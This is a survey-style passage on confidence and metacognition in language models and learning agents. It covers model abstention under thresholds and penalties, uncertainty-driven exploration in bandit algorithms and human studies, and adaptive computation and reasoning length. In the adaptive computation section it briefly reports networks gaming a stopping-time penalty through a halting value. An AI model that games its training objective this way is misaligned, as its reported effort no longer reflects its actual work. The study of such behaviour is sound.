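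The experiment is good evidence that a direction in Gemma's activations controls whether it declines to answer and is related to confidence, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence itself. Steering also improved accuracy only slightly. When steered furthest toward low confidence, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 55.1% when it had to answer all of them.

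### Telling the model where to put the threshold

In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues left the confidence signal unchanged and varied the policy for acting on it. They told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, such as 70%, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. They repeated all 1,000 questions at eleven thresholds. GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, and at any given threshold it declined more often when its phase 1 confidence had been low. The two effects were about equally strong.

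GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that did would be equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold *T* matched its confidence *C*. For GPT-4o, with both in percentage points, the fitted rule is approximately

*T* = 1.8*C* − 97.6.

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already declined half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. One extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold. Kumaran and colleagues call this factor of 1.8 the scale, and a model that took the instruction literally would have a scale of 1.

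| Model | Right answers when it couldn't decline | Questions declined in phase 2 | Scale in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 1.49 |

DeepSeek comes closest to following the instruction, but it switches from answering to declining very gradually. According to its fitted curve, if the prompt told it to answer whenever it was more than 36% sure, it would still decline about a quarter of the questions it was 80% sure of. DeepSeek also knew the most and declined the most in phase 2, so how often a model declines evidently depends on much more than how often it is wrong.

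The table includes only models that declined often enough to study. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it declined only 4% of the questions in phase 2. With the first phase 4 prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and only about a third above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and used the one with which Gemma always declined when the threshold was 100%. They chose the prompt for its effect on declining, not for any link with confidence, so the selection can't explain why Gemma declined more when it was less sure. But the result describes what Gemma can do with a favourable wording. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that language models may converge on using confidence in this way. That goes too far, because one of the five models had to be left out and another needed a special prompt.

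### Telling the model what an error costs

Koriat and Goldsmith told their students the penalty for errors and let them decide how confident to be before answering. Wang and colleagues did the same with ten language models in RiskEval, the framework behind the previous section's results on Humanity's Last Exam. They told the models that a right answer would earn one point, a blank would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose a set number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. Over that range, the best confidence threshold for answering rises from about 9% to 99%.

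The models kept answering nearly every question whatever the penalty for errors. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect how likely one is. But they failed to adjust how confident they had to be before answering. Instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Besides Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues used graduate-level science questions and school mathematics problems. The losses were heavy on the two harder sets, where the models made many more mistakes.

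They also measured how often each model's decision matched the best decision given its own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the matching decision 62% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode only 12%, but DeepSeek's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported 99% confidence in everything and always answered would match perfectly at a penalty of 10, because answering is the best decision at that confidence. So a high score may mean only that a model is overconfident and usually answers.

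When Wang and colleagues imposed the optimal rule from outside, the models' scores improved partly because they answered fewer questions. GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering under a penalty of 10. The rule raised its score from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, which is what it would have got by declining every question. The experiment is strong evidence that these models don't adjust to penalties in a prompt, but much weaker evidence that their confidence contains useful information they fail to use, at least on questions this hard.

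Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also act on a different level of confidence from the one they state. If a model were more confident than it stated, answering would look more sensible. But behaviour stayed the same when the best confidence threshold for answering moved from 9% to 99%, and a fixed level of unstated confidence could explain this only if it were close to certainty.

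### Keeping answers and asking for hints

Cacioli asked 20 models 524 questions across six tasks and had them choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Five of the tasks covered learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention and judgments of size. Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles.

- *Blanket confidence*: the model keeps at least 95% of its answers, right or wrong. Four Gemini models and a reasoning version of Qwen did this on every task.
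- *Blanket withdrawal*: the model keeps at most 10%. Only DeepSeek R1 did this. It got nearly every scored answer right and then withdrew more than nine in ten of them.
- *Selective sensitivity*: the rate of withdrawal is at least 15 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Eight models did this on average, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a difference of 39.4 points.

The other six fell between the profiles. Cacioli relates the profiles to Nelson and Narens's framework but does not claim that they are natural kinds. Moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models, and twelve models changed profile from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference was 8.3 points on the learning task and 93.0 on the size judgments. Each model received each question only once, so some of this variation may be noise. Cacioli is the battery's only author, and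 nobody else has repeated the measurements.

R1's behaviour is the hardest to explain as a use of confidence. R1 was almost always right, so if withdrawing an answer reflected doubt about it, R1 should have withdrawn few. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises so many doubts that it routinely withdraws answers. The Gemini models are less puzzling because, like Ben in the exam with no penalties, they lost nothing by keeping every answer.

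The sixth task comes closer to process regulation. The model could answer each question directly, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earned 1 point without a hint and half a point with one, and declining earned a quarter of a point. Across the 20 models, Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.17 between selective withdrawal and the share of questions that a model answered directly. With so few models, the true figure could lie between about −0.29 and 0.57, so he relies more on individual cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 withdrew their wrong answers selectively but answered 98.6% of the questions in the sixth task directly, and he describes them as monitoring without regulating.

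The payoffs suggest another explanation. A model that answers directly earns *p* points on average, where *p* is its probability of being right without a hint. With a hint it earns at most half a point, so it should answer directly whenever *p* is above 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91 points per question and GPT-5.4 scored 0.84, so asking for a hint would have lowered their scores on most questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 13.9% of questions and scored 0.80. It may regulate itself better than the other two, as Cacioli thinks, or it may just know less.

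The share of direct answers mixes these two things, so its weak correlation with selective withdrawal can't show that judging an answer and seeking help are separate abilities in models, even if monitoring and control seem to develop separately in children. To test whether the abilities are separate in models, Cacioli would need to check whether each model asked for hints on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

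### Taking the decision away from the model

In *MIRROR*, Jason Wang (2026) studied 16 models on two-part tasks whose parts needed different skills. He first gave every model a long test in eight areas, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social judgment, and counted an area as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. In the main experiment, the model could do each part alone, use a tool or pass the part on. Wang counted a *confident failure* whenever a model worked alone on a part in one of its weak areas and got it wrong.

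| Condition | Confident failures, as a share of weak-area parts |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about itself | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own test scores | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| A program outside the model enforces limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that what the models lack is control and not monitoring, and that a program outside the model should therefore make these decisions.

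The 0.143 in the last row depends heavily on how failures are counted. A part that the model passes on never counts as a failure, even if whoever receives it gets it wrong. A program that passed on all the work would bring the figure to zero. So would one that passed on every weak-area part, and in Wang's simulation of such a program the figure is zero, with almost half of all parts handed over. The 0.143 therefore mostly measures how much work the outside program took away, and is weak evidence of whether it took away the right work.

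His figures for the whole system are more informative. Without any handing over, 37% of parts came out right. When the program handed over half the parts, the total was 47% if the recipients got half of them right, 62% if they got four fifths right, and 72% if they got them all right. These figures imply that the models would have got about 29% of the handed-over parts right, and that they got about 45% of the rest right. So the test scores did pick out weaker areas, and outside routing helps if whoever receives the work gets more than 29% of it right. In a trial with tools and human reviewers, the result was 50% right, which is a real gain but far smaller than a fall from 0.600 to 0.143 suggests.

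The headline reduction of 76% is the largest of several. It compares a baseline from three versions of the task with an outside program that ran in only two. Within each of those two versions, the reduction was about 60%. In one set of results, 28% of the parts were missing because calls to the models had failed. If Wang counts the missing parts as errors, the reduction in that set is about 56%.

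It also isn't clear that the models had good self-knowledge to act on. The scores in the second and third rows came from a test that Wang ran, so they are more like the teacher's table of past results than the student's own feeling of confidence. Showing them to a model tests whether it uses information about itself that someone else supplies. In a separate comparison, Wang simulated handing over the parts on which the models were least confident. The models failed on 70.0% of weak-area parts when nothing was handed over. Handing over the 48.6% of all parts with the lowest confidence reduced this to 31.4%, but handing over the same share at random would have reduced it to about 36%. This small difference suggests that the models' confidence carried little information about which parts they would fail, and that the problem lies at least partly in monitoring.

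The step from the second row to the third is easier to interpret, because no outside program handed anything over in either row. The scores alone had not reduced confident failures, but adding an instruction lowered them from 0.605 to 0.514. The models could use the scores to some extent, but mainly when the prompt told them how.

### What moves the threshold

These experiments differ in what the prompt told the model about when to decline.

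| What the prompt supplied | Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to be safe rather than sorry | Kumaran and colleagues | Four models declined 27% to 82% of questions, and a fifth 4% |
| A threshold as a percentage | Kumaran and colleagues | Four models declined more as it rose, one of them only after a change of wording |
| A penalty for errors | Wang and colleagues | Ten models hardly changed |
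| A penalty and an instruction to use confidence | Wang and colleagues | Still hardly any change |
| The model's own test scores | Jason Wang | No improvement |
| The scores and an instruction to act on them | Jason Wang | A modest improvement |

Most of this evidence fits a reading in which confidence has some influence on whether a model declines to answer, but the threshold depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. The threshold would seldom move with the stakes unless the prompt stated where to set it. Telling a model to "use your confidence" would then do little, because the instruction doesn't specify a threshold. Models would also differ from the Haifa students, who raised their thresholds without anyone telling them where to set them.

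There are other possible explanations for the contrast, though. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment and RiskEval used different questions and different models, although some of the models were closely related. A model that declined in phase 4 got advice from an all-knowing model, while one that declined in RiskEval got zero points. A model that has learned to be helpful may decline readily when that leads to a better answer for the user and reluctantly when it leaves the user with nothing. Its choices would then depend on what declining achieves, which is a kind of responsiveness to stakes.

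According to Cacioli, Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses two games to test whether models use their internal confidence strategically, and finds that they do so to a limited extent that depends on the context. This fits the uneven results elsewhere, such as Gemma not responding to one prompt but following its paraphrase, and suggests that any general rule will have exceptions. The newest models in these studies came out in early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Developers could well train a model to respond to penalties, so the flat results in RiskEval reflect how models were trained at the time and may not hold for their successors.

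Even a model that passed all these tests would mostly be filtering its output. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first, so declining took as much work as answering. The models Cacioli tested withdrew answers they had already given. The hint task and the option to use a tool involve more than filtering, but the evidence that models choose according to their confidence is weakest for these two.

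An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same model the same questions under three prompts. The first would include a penalty of 4 points for an error, the second a confidence threshold of 80%, and the third the penalty plus an instruction to work out the threshold before answering. All three call for the same behaviour. If the model declined to answer more often under the second and third prompts than under the first, it could act on a threshold but wouldn't derive one from the penalty unprompted. If only the second prompt made it decline more often, the model would be either getting the threshold wrong or failing to use it, and the researchers could tell which from the number it gave. If none of the prompts made any difference, instructions would not change whatever influence confidence has on that model's behaviour.

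## Uncertainty-directed exploration in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, as Le Pelley's simulated animals did. The agent usually has to act on every turn, so it can't decline the way a classifier can. But it can use its uncertainty to decide what to try next, and that choice determines what it will learn from.

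The standard example is a choice between two slot machines that each pay out one coin with a fixed probability the agent doesn't know. The familiar machine has paid out on 60 of 100 tries and the new machine on 2 of 4. Playing the familiar machine (*exploitation*) looks better by a tenth of a coin per try. Playing the new one (*exploration*) probably earns less now, but four tries are little evidence. If the new machine pays out 70% of the time, an agent that always plays the machine with the higher average may never find out.

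### Bonuses and draws

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed a simple solution, which they called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". After *t* tries in total, the agent gives each machine the score

average payout + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that machine, and plays the machine with the highest score. As Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, explain, the bonus reflects the width of a range that almost certainly contains the machine's true average.

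| | Familiar machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts | 60 of 100 | 2 of 4 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bonus after 104 tries | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| Score | 0.90 | 2.02 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 68% | 32% |

So the agent plays the new machine. If that machine keeps paying out half the time, the agent will play it about 54 times in a row before the two scores are equal, at 0.92.

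That is a lot of exploring, but it is worthwhile in the long run. By Auer and colleagues' formula, a machine that is worse by 0.1 will get, on average, at most about 11,000 of the first million plays. A cruder method, *ε-greedy*, plays the machine with the best average most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If that probability stays at 10%, the worse machine will get, on average, at least 50,000 of the million plays.

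An agent can explore well without estimating uncertainty, though. When Auer and colleagues compared methods in simulations, a version of ε-greedy whose random plays became rarer over time almost always did best if it was tuned to the machines. Its performance fell quickly as the tuning got worse. The main practical benefit of the uncertainty bonus is that the designer needn't know in advance how much the machines differ.

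*Thompson sampling* explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each machine's possible payout rates, draws one rate from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw. For machines that either pay or don't, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose two parameters are wins plus one and losses plus one. The familiar machine's narrow curve, Beta(61, 41), nearly always gives draws between 0.5 and 0.7. The new machine's wide curve, Beta(3, 3), gives the higher draw about 32% of the time. If both records were ten times as long with the same averages, that share would fall to about 10%.

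Thompson sampling also stops trying options that are almost certainly worse. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. An ε-greedy agent would keep trying the second action for as long as it explored.

### When nothing repeats

Counting how often each option has been tried works for slot machines, but an agent playing a video game may never see exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is zero. Engineers use two main substitutes for counting in agents built from neural networks.

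One way to direct exploration by uncertainty is to train several networks to estimate the value of each action, using a different sample of the agent's experience for each network. Suppose five networks all estimate the value of entering a corridor at about 0.6, but their estimates for opening a door are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their disagreement about the door suggests that the agent has little experience of doors. If the agent picks one network at random and follows it for a whole game, it will choose the door over the corridor in 40% of games. This approximates Thompson sampling.

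The other method is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next and to add its prediction error to the agent's reward. The agent then goes to rooms it has never entered, because they are hard to predict. Random static on a television is also hard to predict, so the agent can end up watching it indefinitely. Disagreement between networks is less prone to this problem, because networks that have seen enough static tend to converge on the same average prediction.

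Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly explore in a simpler way, by having the model write several answers to the same problem, with some randomness in the choice of words, and reinforcing the better ones. The answers vary more when the model spreads its probability over many continuations, but it may do so because there are many good answers rather than because it is unsure.

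### How people explore

Psychologists distinguish *directed exploration*, in which people favour the option they know less about, from *random exploration*, in which their choices become more variable. The algorithm UCB1 uses directed exploration, and Thompson sampling uses random exploration.

Directed and random exploration are hard to observe in ordinary choices. People play the slot machines they like and so learn more about them, which means the machine they know least about usually looks worse. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed a task that separates the two kinds of exploration. Later papers that reuse the task, such as *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, describe it in detail. People play a series of games, each with two new slot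 machines whose payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, showing people either one machine once and the other three times, or each machine twice. People then make either one free choice or six.

The number of free choices matters because information is useful only if there are later choices in which to use it. Suppose one machine always gives 60 points and the other gives either 40 every time or 70 every time, with equal probability. Someone with one choice should take the 60, since the other machine averages 55. Someone with six choices should try the unknown machine first. If it gives 70, she can stay with it and earn 6 × 70 = 420, and if it gives 40, she can switch and earn 40 + 5 × 60 = 340. This averages 380, compared with 360 for choosing the known machine every time.

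People behaved accordingly. With six choices, they picked the less familiar machine more often than they did with one, and their choices also became noisier. The comparison between the two game lengths is needed because people might simply like or dislike uncertain options. When they have one choice left, only that preference can draw them to the less familiar machine, so only the increase with six choices counts as exploration.

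There is some evidence that the brain handles directed and random exploration separately. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. However, the experiment doesn't show that the stimulation changed how uncertain people were.

In 2018 Samuel Gershman reported that people's choices between two machines fit a mixture of the two methods. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be a person's estimates of the machines' averages, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ her uncertainty about each, as standard deviations. If she used Thompson sampling with bell-shaped beliefs, she would choose the first machine with probability

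Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With estimates of 60 and 50 and uncertainties of 3 and 4, this is Φ(2), or about 98%. If both uncertainties double, it is Φ(1), or about 84%. So *total* uncertainty makes her less consistent. A bonus for uncertainty depends instead on *relative* uncertainty, *s*₁ − *s*₂, and shifts her choices towards the machine she knows less about. Gershman found both effects. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found them again in two studies with 985 people in total, and reported that people prone to physical symptoms of anxiety explored less in the directed way.

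In these studies, researchers calculate what a person's uncertainty should be from the payouts she has seen. According to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, the evidence on how people themselves compute uncertainty is preliminary.

### Asking people how sure they are

In the main experiment of *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019), 30 people chose between pairs of slot machines that paid up to 100 points. On a quarter of the trials, they instead rated each machine's value and how confident they were in that rating. The researchers counted a choice as exploration if the person picked the machine they had last rated as worth less, which happened on 22.1% of choices.

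People explored more when they were less confident about the value of the machine they preferred. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the odds of exploring were about 45% lower (standardised coefficient −0.59), with the other variables at their averages. People also explored less when the two ratings differed more.

This result doesn't exactly fit either standard method. A UCB1 agent gives a bonus to any machine it has rarely tried, so being unsure about its favourite would make it play the favourite more. Thompson sampling predicts more exploration in that case, but it predicts the same effect from being unsure about the other machine. Boldt and colleagues found that confidence in the other machine had no reliable effect by itself.

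The link between confidence and exploration is also a correlation, and the ratings could be out of date. Suppose a person rates machine A slightly above B without much confidence, and A then pays badly three times. She may now choose B because she thinks it is better, but the analysis would count her choice as exploration. People who are unsure change their minds more easily, so this alone could produce some of the link. A stronger experiment would change confidence without changing the estimated values, as Desender and colleagues did for perception.

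Confidence in a machine's value also differs from confidence in a choice. Someone who deliberately tries the worse-looking machine may be quite sure it is worse. Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, expected people who made such a choice to report confidence in their total reward but not in their immediate reward. Their 250 participants explored more when they had more choices left, but did not report the expected difference in confidence. So people can explore sensibly even when their reported confidence doesn't reflect the reason for exploring.

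### Is exploration self-regulation?

The best reason to count uncertainty-directed exploration as metacognition is that the agent's uncertainty affects its later processing. A classifier that sends a doubtful email to a clerk will treat the next such email in the same way. An agent that plays the new machine 54 times has a different estimate of it afterwards, and may switch to it permanently. This resembles uncertainty sampling, except that the agent also receives the payouts from its choices while it learns. The agent easily passes the causal test too. If an engineer changes only the new machine's *n*, the number of recorded plays, from 4 to 100 in the bonus formula, the machine's score falls from 2.02 to 0.80 and the agent plays the familiar machine.

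The signal is the weakest point, because a count of tries is a fact about the record that anyone with the log could read off. The count predicts how accurate the agent's estimate is (the typical error is about 0.05 after 100 tries and 0.25 after 4), but only if the agent has averaged its results correctly. If a fault replaced the stored average for the familiar machine with a random number, the count would still be 100 and the bonus 0.30, so the agent would explore exactly as if its estimate were sound. The dolphin raised the same problem, since its choices could have followed the tones rather than its own hearing. Disagreement among several networks is a better signal because it comes from the estimates themselves, and it would increase if a fault scrambled each network separately.

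Human confidence is closer to disagreement than to a count, because confidence can fall after a new observation and a count can only go up. In Boldt and colleagues' first experiment, people became less confident in a machine's value after a surprising payout, with a correlation of the same sign in 20 of 21 participants. The researchers took this as evidence against Bayesian learning, arguing that each new observation should reduce a Bayesian learner's uncertainty. That is true of some Bayesian learners but not of the Thompson sampler above. If a machine has paid out on all of its first 8 tries, the standard deviation of the sampler's belief is 0.09, and one failure raises it to 0.11.

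A different objection is that the agent's uncertainty is about the world rather than about the agent itself. "The new machine might pay out 70% of the time" is a thought about a machine. But *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* warns that the agent draws from its beliefs about the payout *rate*, not from its predictions of the next payout. After 10,000 tries of a machine that pays out half the time, the next payout is still as unpredictable as ever, but the agent is almost certain of the rate and has no reason to explore. The uncertainty that drives exploration therefore measures how much the agent has learned, even though the belief itself is about a machine. This answers the objection only in part, because a Thompson sampler never assesses that uncertainty as a separate step. The width of its beliefs affects its draws, but no second process takes that width as input, so it is hard to say where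 Nelson and Narens's meta level would be.

### Learning how much to explore

UCB1 fails the test of responsiveness to stakes. An agent with only one play left should choose the familiar machine, but UCB1 still chooses the new one because its formula includes the number of plays so far and not the number remaining. Thompson sampling has the same limitation. Wilson and colleagues' participants did better than either algorithm, since they explored less when they had only one choice left.

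An engineer could fix this by multiplying the bonus by a weight *c* and having the agent learn *c*. The agent could play thousands of games, some with one choice and some with six, try values of *c* between 0 and 1, and keep the value that earns the most reward in each kind of game. It should learn a weight of 0 for games with one choice and a larger weight for games with six. Its policy would then respond to the stakes without anyone rewriting the rule, but only in the kinds of game it had practised. The signal would be no better, since the agent could learn the ideal weight for a count that still did not reflect whether an estimate had been scrambled.

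In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of Atari video games. It trained a family of policies that gave different weights to a novelty bonus, and a separate controller learned during training which policies earned the most points in each game. The controller treated each policy like a slot machine with an unknown payout and chose among them using a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule, which the engineers had fixed in advance.

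## Adaptive computation and the length of reasoning

An agent that plays slot machines uses about the same amount of computation for every choice, but someone working through a set of puzzles also has to decide how long to spend on each. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman has studied this decision by asking people, while they are still thinking, how confident they are.

Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 44 students 30 word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" ("apple"). The students rated their confidence after three seconds, every 15 seconds after that, and once more when they answered. Their confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but they were still least confident in their slowest answers. In one group, students kept working on the moderately quick puzzles when their initial confidence averaged 33%,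 but submitted answers to the slowest puzzles at the same average confidence.

Ackerman explains this by proposing that people lower their confidence threshold for answering as time passes. Suppose a student's threshold starts at 80% and drops by half a percentage point per second, while her confidence rises at the same rate. If she starts a puzzle at 70% confidence, the two meet after 10 seconds and she answers with 75% confidence. If she starts at 30%, they meet after 50 seconds, at 55%. With a threshold fixed at 80%, she would answer after 20 and 100 seconds, with 80% confidence both times.

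The effort-first account of judgments also predicts that people will be less confident in slow answers. But students' confidence rose as they struggled, and it should have fallen if they were judging difficulty only by the time they had spent. The evidence for a falling threshold is weaker than the evidence for rising confidence. Half the students could press a "don't know" button, and most of them used it, yet they still submitted slow answers that they doubted. Ackerman infers that these answers had come to seem good enough. However, nothing in the procedure she describes made a wrong answer worse than "don't know", so a student had reason to submit an answer she was only 33% confident in, whatever her standards were.

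By 2014 Ackerman's model had two stopping rules, the falling threshold and a time limit. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, adds a third, a low level of confidence at which people give up. In three experiments with 596 people, the number of questions they gave up on varied with the conditions, but the confidence at which they gave up stayed much the same across incentives, tasks and wordings of the opt-out button.

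### A network that learns when to stop

Most neural networks do the same amount of calculation for every input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network vary how much it does. A recurrent network applies the same calculation repeatedly to its own internal state. Graves added a *halting unit*, which computes a number between 0 and 1 from that state after each step. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches 0.99.

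Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The total is 0.4 after two steps, so the network continues, and 1.1 after three, so it stops. The output is a weighted average over the steps. The first two steps have weights equal to their halting values, and the last step gets the remainder:

R = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6.

If the probability of "yes" is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three steps, the network's answer is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.71.

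Without a charge for computing, the network would tend to run for as long as it could. Graves therefore defines a *ponder cost*, the number of steps plus the remainder, which here is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Training minimises

error + τ × ponder cost,

where τ is the price of computation. Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the remainder to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. Training therefore pushes the halting values up, and the network stops sooner, unless the extra steps reduce the error by enough to pay for themselves.

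Graves tested the method on parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. The network saw all 64 entries of each list at once. Without the halting unit, it got almost 40% of the lists wrong, not much better than guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. In predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the method brought no large gain, but the network took more steps where the text was harder to predict, such as at the spaces between words. The results depended heavily on τ, which the engineer has to choose by hand.

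The halting value need not measure how close the network is to finishing. When Graves penalised networks for their average stopping time instead, they learned to set the first halting value just below the limit, then output zeros until the step where they stopped. A network that did this with a first value of 0.98 and ran for 20 steps would be penalised for only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 steps. It could then make its last output very large, so that the final step dominated the average despite its tiny weight. The halting value still controlled when the network stopped, but it had become a way of avoiding the penalty.

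*PonderNet* (2021) later changed the rule by treating each halting value as the chance of stopping at that step if the network has reached it, so values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 give probabilities of 0.10, 0.27 and 0.44, with 0.19 left for later steps. It averages the steps' errors instead of their outputs, so each step has to produce a usable answer by itself. In a related approach called *early exit*, a network skips its remaining layers once it has done enough computation. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) does this in an image classifier, using Graves's halting scores to decide when to skip the remaining layers.

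### Do models think longer about harder problems?

Developers train current reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a *trace*, before they answer. These models have no separate halting unit and stop reasoning when they write a marker that ends the trace. Each token (a word or part of one) takes computation to produce, so the length of the trace shows how much computation the model has used.

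Across problems, trace length roughly follows difficulty. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues, who had found that models write longer traces on problems that take people longer. One task had 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule that transforms coloured grids. On this task, the correlation between trace length and human solving time was positive for all five reasoning models, but only between 0.16 and 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, which does not produce a separate trace, it was −0.05.

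People and models differed more in how long their failed attempts lasted. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, presumably because some people gave up early. Models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. Wang found a similar pattern on intuitive reasoning problems. On a third task, involving relations between items, the result depended on how he fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors. Even the puzzle result is open to another explanation, because each model tried each puzzle only once. A failed trace may be long because the model found that particular puzzle hard, not because it tends to persist with failing attempts.

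*ShorterBetter* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing attempts by the same model. Two small models answered 150 mathematics and science problems ten times each, and the researchers kept the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On average, wrong answers were 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other. In *U-Space* (2026), across three models and four sets of questions, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

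Researchers often call this *overthinking*, but the numbers alone don't show that the extra tokens were wasted. A model that makes an early mistake may need more tokens to correct it, and may sometimes succeed. Wang's analysis of the text is more direct evidence of waste. On the relational task, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in right traces of the same length.

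*Underthinking* is stopping when more reasoning would have helped. Comparing lengths of reasoning doesn't reveal it, so researchers have to make the model continue. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by adding a cue such as "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish too soon. Its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 51.5%, but the cost per question more than doubled, from $0.29 to $0.67. The model had therefore stopped too early on some questions, though making it continue was an expensive way to correct its answers.

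Longer reasoning is sometimes associated with better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of problems with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest, where 1 is perfect. The correlations between trace length and score were small, and statistically significant for only two models.

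### Setting the length from outside

Many developers offer an *effort setting*, which lets the user ask for more or less reasoning. On the leaderboard for a set of programming problems that Cao and colleagues use, OpenAI's o4-mini scores 80.2% at high effort and 74.2% at medium. The benefit depends on the task. Wang, Vankov and colleagues found that more effort made little difference to accuracy in five of the six tasks they examined.

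A *router* is a program that reads each request and sends it to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. If it sends a request for a translation to the fast model and a request for a proof to the slow one, the harder request will get more computation. But the router chooses before either model has begun, so it can't respond to how the work is going.

Developers can also make a model's reasoning shorter through training. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a trace for its usefulness minus its length:

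reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the trace ÷ probability without it) − γ × number of tokens.

Suppose a trace raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%. The log-probability rises by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so if γ is 0.001 per token, the trace is worth writing if it is no longer than 1,386 tokens. On an easy question, where reasoning raises the probability only from 90% to 99%, a trace is worth writing only if it is shorter than about 95 tokens. Models trained this way do write longer traces for harder problems.

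This is a better rule than a fixed limit because it takes into account how much reasoning helps. But the reward is available only in training, where the developer knows the right answer. The model could earn it by learning to notice when it is making no progress, or just by learning to write long traces for geometry questions and short ones for spelling questions.

### Reading confidence off the effort

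Koriat and colleagues found that people who studied a word for longer because it was difficult were less sure they would remember it. The length of a model's reasoning trace may similarly indicate whether its answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) discusses work by Devic and colleagues, who found that length became a useful signal of confidence after developers trained models to reason. They also found that length correlated above 0.8 with how often a trace contained the tokens at which the model was least certain what to write next. A long trace may therefore be one in which the model was unsure at many points.

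*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* disputes that training to reason is necessary. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The student in the opening section, with her ten practice questions, would score 0.80. On 500 mathematics problems, ranking shorter answers as better scored 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, with an average of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. When the researchers moved to a different kind of problem, the scores fell by 0.079 to 0.220. Length is therefore a good signal within one kind of question but transfers poorly to another, since a typical proof is longer than a typical sum whether or not either is right.

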